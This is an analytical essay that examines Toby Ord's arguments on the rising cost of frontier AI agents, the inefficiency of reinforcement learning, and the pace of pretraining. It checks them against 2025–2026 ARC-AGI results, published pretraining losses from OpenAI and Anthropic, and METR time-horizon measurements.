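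The improvement was also uneven over time. All of the fall in Zhu's index came in 2025, with none from January to July 2026. Seven months is too short to establish that the trend has ended, particularly as the interval for those months includes both a moderate fall and a moderate rise. The difference between the two periods does show that a yearly average can be a poor forecast of the next half-year.

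### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Ord's December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, provides his evidence on the cost of the best AI performance. METR had found that agents could complete increasingly long software tasks. It reports each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord wanted to know whether companies were achieving these longer horizons by using ever more compute. Since GPT-2, he writes, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in the tokens they write per task. Without efficiency gains, these increases together would make a task about 400 million times as expensive.

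A rising cost per task would not matter much if the tasks grew longer at the same rate, because the cost of a given amount of work would stay the same. Ord therefore divides the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. If it cost $60 for an agent to attempt a job that takes a person two hours, the agent's hourly cost would be $30, however long the agent took.

Ord could not answer his question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR wants to find the best a model can do and keeps adding compute until performance stops improving, sometimes far past that point. He instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The agents' curves rise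 and then flatten.

He marks two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a line with a slope of 1, and the sweet spot is where the cheapest such line just touches the model's curve. (Ord also says that this is where marginal returns start to diminish. On an S-shaped curve that happens somewhat earlier, but the lowest hourly cost is still at the point he marks.)

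The "saturation point" is where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, a threshold Ord acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. At that point, spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. If the curve kept that slope, doubling the horizon would multiply the cost by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

The table gives his readings for three models, in dollars per hour of human work. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

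| Model | Hourly cost at a cheaper point | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, these rates imply about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, while an engineer would charge $180. o3 also fails half the time, so even if the customer could spot every failure at no cost and try again, each success would take two attempts on average and cost about $1,050.

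On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially. He compares the most expensive results to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but which few people could afford to drive to work. He argues that if the pattern continued, practical uses of agents would lag further and further behind METR's published trend.

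The data are too weak to establish such a trend. Ord says the chart covers few models and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated trend lines. Some curves jump at the end because the models did not submit their answers until the last moment. The prices METR used for OpenAI's models were apparently estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower, which would bring o3 below the human rate. A later METR chart, which covered more models and used tokens instead of dollars, showed the same correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

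Epoch AI objects that every model in the analysis was among the best available when it came out. The chart shows what customers paid for a new ability at launch, not what the same ability cost a year later. Ord allows for this in his essay, where he says that customers would have to wait for the costs to come down. However, Roodman's benchmarks cover science, mathematics and games, so they don't show that the cost of a two-hour programming job falls 13-fold a year. Agents often need many steps to finish such a job, as Epoch AI itself points out, and making them more concise may save less.

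### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find simple but language models used to find very hard, gives a rough test of Ord's expectations. The high-compute version of o3 scored 88% at what seemed to be a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle. Ord noted in his January 2025 log-x essay on Forethought's site that an untrained person would solve one for $3. He expected costs to fall roughly fourfold a year, based on Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and compute that was getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the 1,000-fold reduction needed to match the human cost would take about five years.

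Ord cautioned that the threefold figure described training, and that nobody knew whether inference would improve faster or slower. His best guess was that in less than six years AI would beat o3's score for what a human would cost.

On 2 April 2025 Ord reported that the ARC-AGI team had raised its cost estimate for the low-compute version of o3 from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and he inferred that the high-compute version had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. The team had noticed that its original figure was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model, so it used o1-pro's prices until OpenAI released o3. The increase was a provisional correction of a guess and doesn't show that reasoning was becoming more expensive, but it does mean that any forecast started from a figure uncertain by a factor of ten.

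Ord wrote that the high-compute version's cost covered 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, with about 137 pages written per attempt. That came to about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve one of the puzzles in about four minutes. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and did better than expected from the earlier trend.

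How long a price takes to fall depends on the size of the gap and the yearly rate. If the price has to fall by a factor *F* and falls by a factor *r* each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r}$$

| Yearly fall in price | Years for a 1,000-fold fall ($3,000 to $3) | Years for a 10,000-fold fall ($30,000 to $3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Ord, 2025) | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 5-fold (Epoch AI, low) | 4.3 | 5.7 |
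| 10-fold (Epoch AI, high) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Roodman's rate is more than three times Ord's, but it only about halves the wait, because the reductions compound. The slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe makes little difference to the wait. If the annual rate slid from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price would fall roughly 300-fold, and the rest of the 1,000-fold reduction would take most of another year.

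By December 2026, nearly two years had passed since Ord's forecast. If costs fell four-fold a year, a $3,000 cost would have dropped to a little under $200 by then, and if they fell 13-fold a year, to about $20, which is still above $3.

Purpose-built systems seem to have become cheaper than people sooner. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the private test of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the benchmark, with the winner at 91.25%. The best score in the previous year's competition was 24%. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entries have a compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. If the 2026 entries kept to that budget, they did well on the newer puzzles for less than a person would charge.

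The newer puzzles also appear to be harder for machines. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in the original set but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. This added difficulty makes the competition result look like a faster improvement than Ord expected. But the teams built their systems for this one kind of puzzle, while o3 was a general model that OpenAI had also tuned for the benchmark. A specialised program that solves these puzzles for 42 cents can't review a contract, so the case is better evidence about the cost of solving the puzzles than about the cost of general reasoning.

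### What the best models cost in 2026

The newest general models give mixed evidence on whether the best performance is getting more expensive. Claude Fable 5.1 led the overall index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, when Anthropic released it in September. It also cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of re-reading stored text by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). That fits Ord's view that customers pay more for frontier models, but the increase is much smaller than the thirtyfold rise he associated with the first reasoning models.

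OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was expensive to run on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% using a standard set-up, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and that the whole test cost about $26,000. When ARC Prize preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, the score rose to 99.9% and the cost fell to about $19,000. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect the cost of using it.

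More surprisingly, increasing the model's reasoning effort often saved money. In the standard set-up, the model scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. With more reasoning, it planned better and finished the games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls and tokens. In the o1 chart, by contrast, every gain in accuracy took a multiple of the compute. An agent may avoid an hour of repairs by taking an extra minute to choose the right approach, but longer reasoning won't save money on every task. A single exam question, for example, has no later moves to save.

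A new ability that is expensive at launch may not stay expensive for long. If Ord's figures for o3 are right, it cost about three times as much per hour as a human on 1.5-hour tasks, or six times as much after allowing for failures. If agents' costs fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates they do for other work, the sixfold gap would close in about eight months at 13-fold a year, or in a little over a year at fivefold.

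Ord predicted that the delay would keep growing, which would require launch prices to keep rising relative to human wages. If the hourly cost of the best agents at launch doubled every year while the price of each fixed ability fell 13-fold a year, the delay before new abilities became affordable would grow by about three months a year. If prices fell only fourfold a year, it would grow by six months a year. If launch prices stayed at the same multiple of human wages, practical use would still trail the frontier, but by a constant amount.

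## How much reinforcement learning adds, and whether gains from training have run out

Whether the best models keep getting more expensive at launch depends partly on how much of their improvement comes from training, which a developer pays for only once. In three essays from autumn 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning (RL) adds little by itself, that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer, and that developers would soon be unable to afford much more RL training. He also believed that pretraining scaling had stalled. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that help check that belief.

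### The information argument

The earliest of the three essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from one toss of a fair coin. In general, an event to which the observer had given probability *p* carries

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits, so surprising events carry more information than expected ones.

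In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every step. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the correct token provides between 16 and 17 bits of information. As the model improves, it gives the correct token a higher probability and so gets less information from it. Once that probability is typically 1 in 8, each token provides 3 bits, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. Ord therefore estimates that pretraining provides about 3 to 16 bits per token.

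In the usual kind of RL for reasoning, the model writes a whole attempt before software marks it right or wrong. That mark gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Ord considers attempts of 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, so the model gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token from the shortest and a millionth from the longest. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 16 million times as much information per token. Ord's headline range is lower, at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much per hour of training. Either way, the gap widens as developers train agents on longer tasks, because each mark covers more tokens.

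A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes one attempt in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the expected "fail". A problem the model almost always solves is just as uninformative. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems as their models improve.

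The calculation limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Much of the information in ordinary text is incidental detail, while a verdict on a proof concerns whether a method works, which is what the developer wants the model to know. A few bits can also make a large difference if the base model already has the right habits in its repertoire. Picking the best of 1,000 ways to approach a problem takes only about 10 bits. RL can also teach things that no human text contains. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord grants that RL has a record of taking systems past human level by finding new ways to solve problems.

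Ord predicts that gains from RL will be narrower and less general than gains from pretraining. A model that learns to predict the whole internet has to learn some law, chemistry and cookery, but a few bits of information about programming tasks will mostly improve its programming. Companies' current use of RL fits this prediction. Epoch AI writes that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new domains rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data. Anthropic would have less reason to build so many if skill in one environment carried over freely to the rest. This is weak evidence, though, because developers may also use variety to get general skills out of RL.

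Developers can also give a model more feedback than a single verdict. A second model can grade each step of a solution, so a 20-step attempt yields up to 20 bits instead of one. In some forms of distillation, a stronger model gives its own probabilities for every token of the weaker model's output, which makes the feedback about as dense as in pretraining. A step-by-step grader can be wrong, however, and a model under heavy training may learn to write steps that score well whether or not they are correct. Distillation needs a teacher with information or abilities the student lacks, so it is better suited to making cheap copies of the best model than to improving on it. The teacher can, however, be the same model with an advantage, such as access to the correct answer. According to 凤凰网, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also raised the possibility that labs might move ordinary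 next-token prediction into the RL stage. The one-bit limit therefore applies to pass/fail RL, and a developer that found it too restrictive could add other kinds of training.

### How Ord divided the gains of Claude Sonnet 3.7

If the information argument is right, RL should teach a model slowly, but reasoning models improved quickly. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) tried to explain the mismatch by measuring how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from the longer reasoning that RL made possible.

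Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already estimated the split using Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which can run with extended thinking on or off. They compared both modes with the base model and suggested that training and longer reasoning each accounted for about half the gain. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 still reasoned in its visible answers and wrote about twice as many tokens as the base model, so some of the gain that seemed to come from training came from longer reasoning.

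Ord corrected for this by plotting scores against the number of tokens written, on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's results at different lengths formed a nearly straight line. He extended the line back to the number of tokens the base model had used and measured how far the base model's score fell below it. This gap is the "RL boost", the improvement when the number of tokens is held fixed. He credited the rest of the gain, from that point on the line up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to inference scaling.

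On MATH level 5, the hardest part of a competition mathematics benchmark, RL raised the score by 6 percentage points. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Ord made the same comparison on GPQA Diamond and a mock version of the AIME.

| Benchmark | RL boost, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
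| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight line is least reliable on the mock AIME, where the base model scored close to zero. Scores can't go below zero, so the true curve must flatten there. Ord reports that even with an S-shaped curve, the RL boost is still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

He also had to guess which base model Anthropic had used and, like Ho and Berg, assumed it was the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, commonly called Sonnet 3.6. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base, some of the 6 points would have come from pretraining, and RL would have contributed even less. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 support his guess. 凤凰网 gives the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The equal losses make it unlikely that better pretraining explains much of the difference,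 though they don't prove that Anthropic reused one base model.

The percentages also depend on how one credits a joint effect. RL alone would have added 6 points, but the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without it, so one could reasonably credit both for the other 28 points. Ord's split is easier to defend as an account of costs, because a customer who wants those 28 points has to buy the longer reasoning every time.

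All three results come from one early reasoning model. Ord says it would be even more important to study later generations, to see whether ten times as much RL raises the whole line, steepens it or only extends it. Outsiders can't do this well with public models, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL, so comparing releases would overstate RL's effect.

### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

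Ord's next essay returns to the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart to estimate the gains from that further scaling. He reads both horizontal axes as covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Over that range, RL raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%.

RL therefore added a little over 16 points for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with the 30 that longer thinking added. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. If *I* is the multiple of inference compute and *R* the multiple of RL compute that has the same effect, then

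$$R = I^2$$

Tripling inference is worth about a tenfold increase in RL, and a hundredfold increase in inference is worth a 10,000-fold increase in RL. (With the unrounded readings, the second figure would be about 4,300, which is as close as anyone could expect from a chart with no numbers on its axes.)

Ord checked the rule against a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. It showed accuracy on another version of the AIME as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude, three during o1's training and one more for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which matches the first chart well.

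Comparisons of finished models gave a similar answer. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on a software benchmark. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, and Ord says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. The comparison of o1 and o3 is stronger, because OpenAI's later figures put their pretraining losses at 0.904 and 0.902, so a better base model can't explain much of the threefold saving in tokens. Better RL tasks and methods could still explain much of it, in which case the extra compute contributed less than Ord thought.

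Ord also compares RL with pretraining. By his rounded count, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute. He cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. He squares 1,000 to estimate that one GPT-sized jump would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

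This poor rate of return didn't matter at first, because RL was a small part of the cost of training. Ord supposes that RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3. The tenfold increase would then have raised the total cost of training by less than a tenth. For a company with many customers, that is much cheaper than tripling the length of every answer. The table extends his example to further tenfold increases, each of which should give roughly the same gain.

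| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He estimated that the industry had by then scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. By his calculation, using RL to get an improvement as large as the step between GPT generations would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that xAI used to train Grok 4 with five 200,000-GPU data centres, and would use five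 years of the world's electricity.

In October 2025 Ord therefore forecast that RL might be scaled up another tenfold, giving one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5. He expected this to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### How much a steeper curve would change

Epoch AI wrote in its February 2026 newsletter that the 10,000-fold figure deserves "a grain of salt", because Ord read slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and because such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

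Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the RL algorithm. It cites a paper on RL scaling laws that compares Scaled RL with GRPO, a widely used method in which the model attempts a problem several times and learns from how each attempt did relative to the group. Scaled RL's slope was more than twice as steep on comparable benchmarks. The experiments used far less compute than OpenAI spent on o1 and o3, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and that better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably steepened the curve since.

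A steeper slope is the kind of progress Ord values most. A steeper slope for RL would change his estimate a great deal, because the estimate uses the ratio of the slopes as an exponent. The table shows how his two main figures change if the slope for RL is closer to the slope for inference.

| RL slope compared with inference slope | RL increase worth 100-fold inference | RL increase worth one GPT-sized jump |
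|---|---|---|
| Half (Ord's reading) | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Three-quarters | about 460-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Equal | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

Doubling the slope of RL would therefore remove its disadvantage and reduce the millionfold figure to a thousandfold. Even then, a company whose RL compute already equalled its pretraining compute would need about 500 times its total training compute to get a GPT-sized jump from RL alone. Epoch AI's objection is a good reason to distrust the millionfold figure, but it does less to weaken Ord's conclusion that RL stops being cheap once it makes up half the cost of training.

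The forecast has not had a clean test, because no leading lab has published figures for its RL compute. OpenAI kept improving its models after October 2025 with little help from pretraining, at least for a while. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in their pretraining results, although OpenAI released the two models almost three years apart. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) at 150.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 155.1. At the recent trend, a gain of that size would take about four months rather than two. It could have come from more RL, better RL or more reasoning per question, and Ord had already allowed for one more jump.

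Some forecasters expect RL and other post-training to go much further. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is a judgement, and they don't estimate how much compute the post-training would need. If they are right, RL might still lead to AI that finds better methods by itself, even with a poor return on compute.

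### What happened to pretraining

The claim that pretraining had stalled was hard to check in 2025, because labs treated their losses as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a common basis for safety standards. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with the same kind of data for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper on which Ord had built *The Scaling Paradox*.

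Both companies measure the base model, so the figures leave out any gains from RL. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904. 凤凰网 reports that the loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an internal model from November 2026.

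In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law, if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should instead fall by a slightly smaller amount each year, because it falls by the same percentage each time.

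From GPT-4o to the internal model, the loss fell by 19%. Under the 2020 scaling law, the 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would reduce loss by about the same amount. The law's exponent may be different for code and for newer models, so this comparison is approximate. Still, OpenAI seems to have improved pretraining by close to a full GPT generation, with most of the improvement coming within a year of Ord's essay.

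Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, describes a criticism he linked to, which is that OpenAI tested its models on code and recent models train on more of it. A model could therefore look like a better learner in general only because it had read more programs. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely, though he says OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

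Two other sets of measurements make a pure artefact less likely. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026. Its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different data and units, but 凤凰网 gives enough of them to compare rates over time. The loss fell by about 11% in the 15 months from Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), by another 10% in the 22 months to the release of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), and by a further 10% in the 7 months to an internal model (November 2026).

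The last interval is somewhat too short because it runs from a released model to an unreleased one, and companies usually finish models some time before releasing them. Among released models, the loss fell by only about 5% from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which came out later the same year. Anthropic's models therefore improved faster than before, but not nearly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's sudden improvement may have been partly catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research producing results all at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the computing capacity it had built up. The data fit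 this well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the internal model in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average. A lab that improved steadily at that rate would have reached the same point without a sudden acceleration.

Whether the faster rate continues matters a great deal. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. Reaching that range would take between eight months and a little over a year at gw's smoother average, and between one and a half and two and a half years at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

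### What this does to Ord's case

Ord described OpenAI accurately for the period in which he was writing. Its models' losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached 0.876. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Others read the same chart as evidence that nothing had stalled. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that work on pretraining had merely become boring while RL got most of the attention. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's nearly three years of flat losses.

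Ord wrongly expected the stall in pretraining to last. In October 2025 he wrote that inference was "the remaining form of compute-scaling", but within months pretraining was improving faster than at any time since GPT-4. Ord also distinguishes between giving a model more time and making it more intelligent. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought as the loss falls. Epoch AI noticed the same trend in February and thought RL was probably not the cause. This looks like a gain in intelligence in Ord's sense, because a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning is not relying on extra time.

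It is much less clear whether developers achieved these gains by using more compute. Raschka wants OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, because without that nobody outside the company can tell how much compute each improvement took. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. He also discloses that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, which fits the view that companies stopped multiplying the compute in each training run.

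Neither company's data contradict Ord's view that better algorithms lower only the constant in his scaling law. But the data do weaken the practical lesson he drew from it, since a lab can evidently keep making much better base models without enormous training runs. Compute still explains part of the improvement. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If a company spends a billion dollars of compute on experiments and finds a better training method, that compute has made its models more intelligent, though less predictably than scaling up training would.

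### Whether scores rose as fast as the loss fell

If base models improved several times faster in 2026, one might expect benchmark scores to have done so too. The table combines figures from Kaplan's post, as 凤凰网 reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-ups. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

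| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

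The early rows show how much a model can gain after pretraining. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The 22-point rise reflects both RL and longer reasoning, so it is compatible with Ord's finding that longer reasoning supplied most of the gain.

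Ivanov's study of open-weight models roughly divides recent progress between better base models and everything else. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models whose bases had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. The rest accompanied better base models, a much larger share than Ord's account of stalled pretraining would suggest. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

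Scores sped up once, well before the loss did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best ECI score then grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Reasoning models arrived and the industry turned to RL at roughly the same time. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

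In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still growing in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) compares the pace of progress at different companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both speedups came from large-scale RL, which benefited Anthropic about a year later than OpenAI, though many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research. The benefit from large-scale RL raises each company's rate of progress only once, so it gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

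METR pointed out in November that the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 came with no comparable change in scores. Anthropic's scores may have started rising faster. They rose by about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, and its internal models then gained 10.5 points between August and November, but three models in three months are weak evidence of a trend.

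Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers proposed in December to explain the gap between the loss of OpenAI's models and their benchmark scores. They suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss depends on one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. Scores could then rise steadily if labs first improved how their models use long outputs and later improved their predictions. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its usual reports.

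If that is roughly what happened, one part of Ord's forecast may be more accurate than it seems. Pretraining would have contributed more than before at OpenAI while scores rose at much the same pace, so RL and longer reasoning must have contributed less, as Ord expected once RL was no longer cheap. This inference assumes that a one-point gain in ECI represents the same improvement at 170 as at 130, which nobody has shown.

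## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

METR designed the time horizon to measure how long a job an AI model can finish alone, which a capability index doesn't show. Ord's estimates of agents' hourly costs rely on this measure. In May 2025 he used METR's data to propose a simple law for how success falls as tasks get longer. It implied that agents would become dependable at a task years after they could first do it half the time. Ord has since given up part of the law. The correction makes the outlook better for very long tasks but worse for anyone who needs 99% reliability.

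### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same 170 tasks to people and to AI agents. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took between one minute and 30 hours, including a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

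The people were professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average. Their attempts came to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each agent tried each task about eight times. Software scored the attempts, and the researchers counted each as a pass or a fail. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

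$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where *S*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls. At *t* = *T*₅₀ the chance is one half, so *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. The agents themselves are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results.

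GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

### The horizons in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

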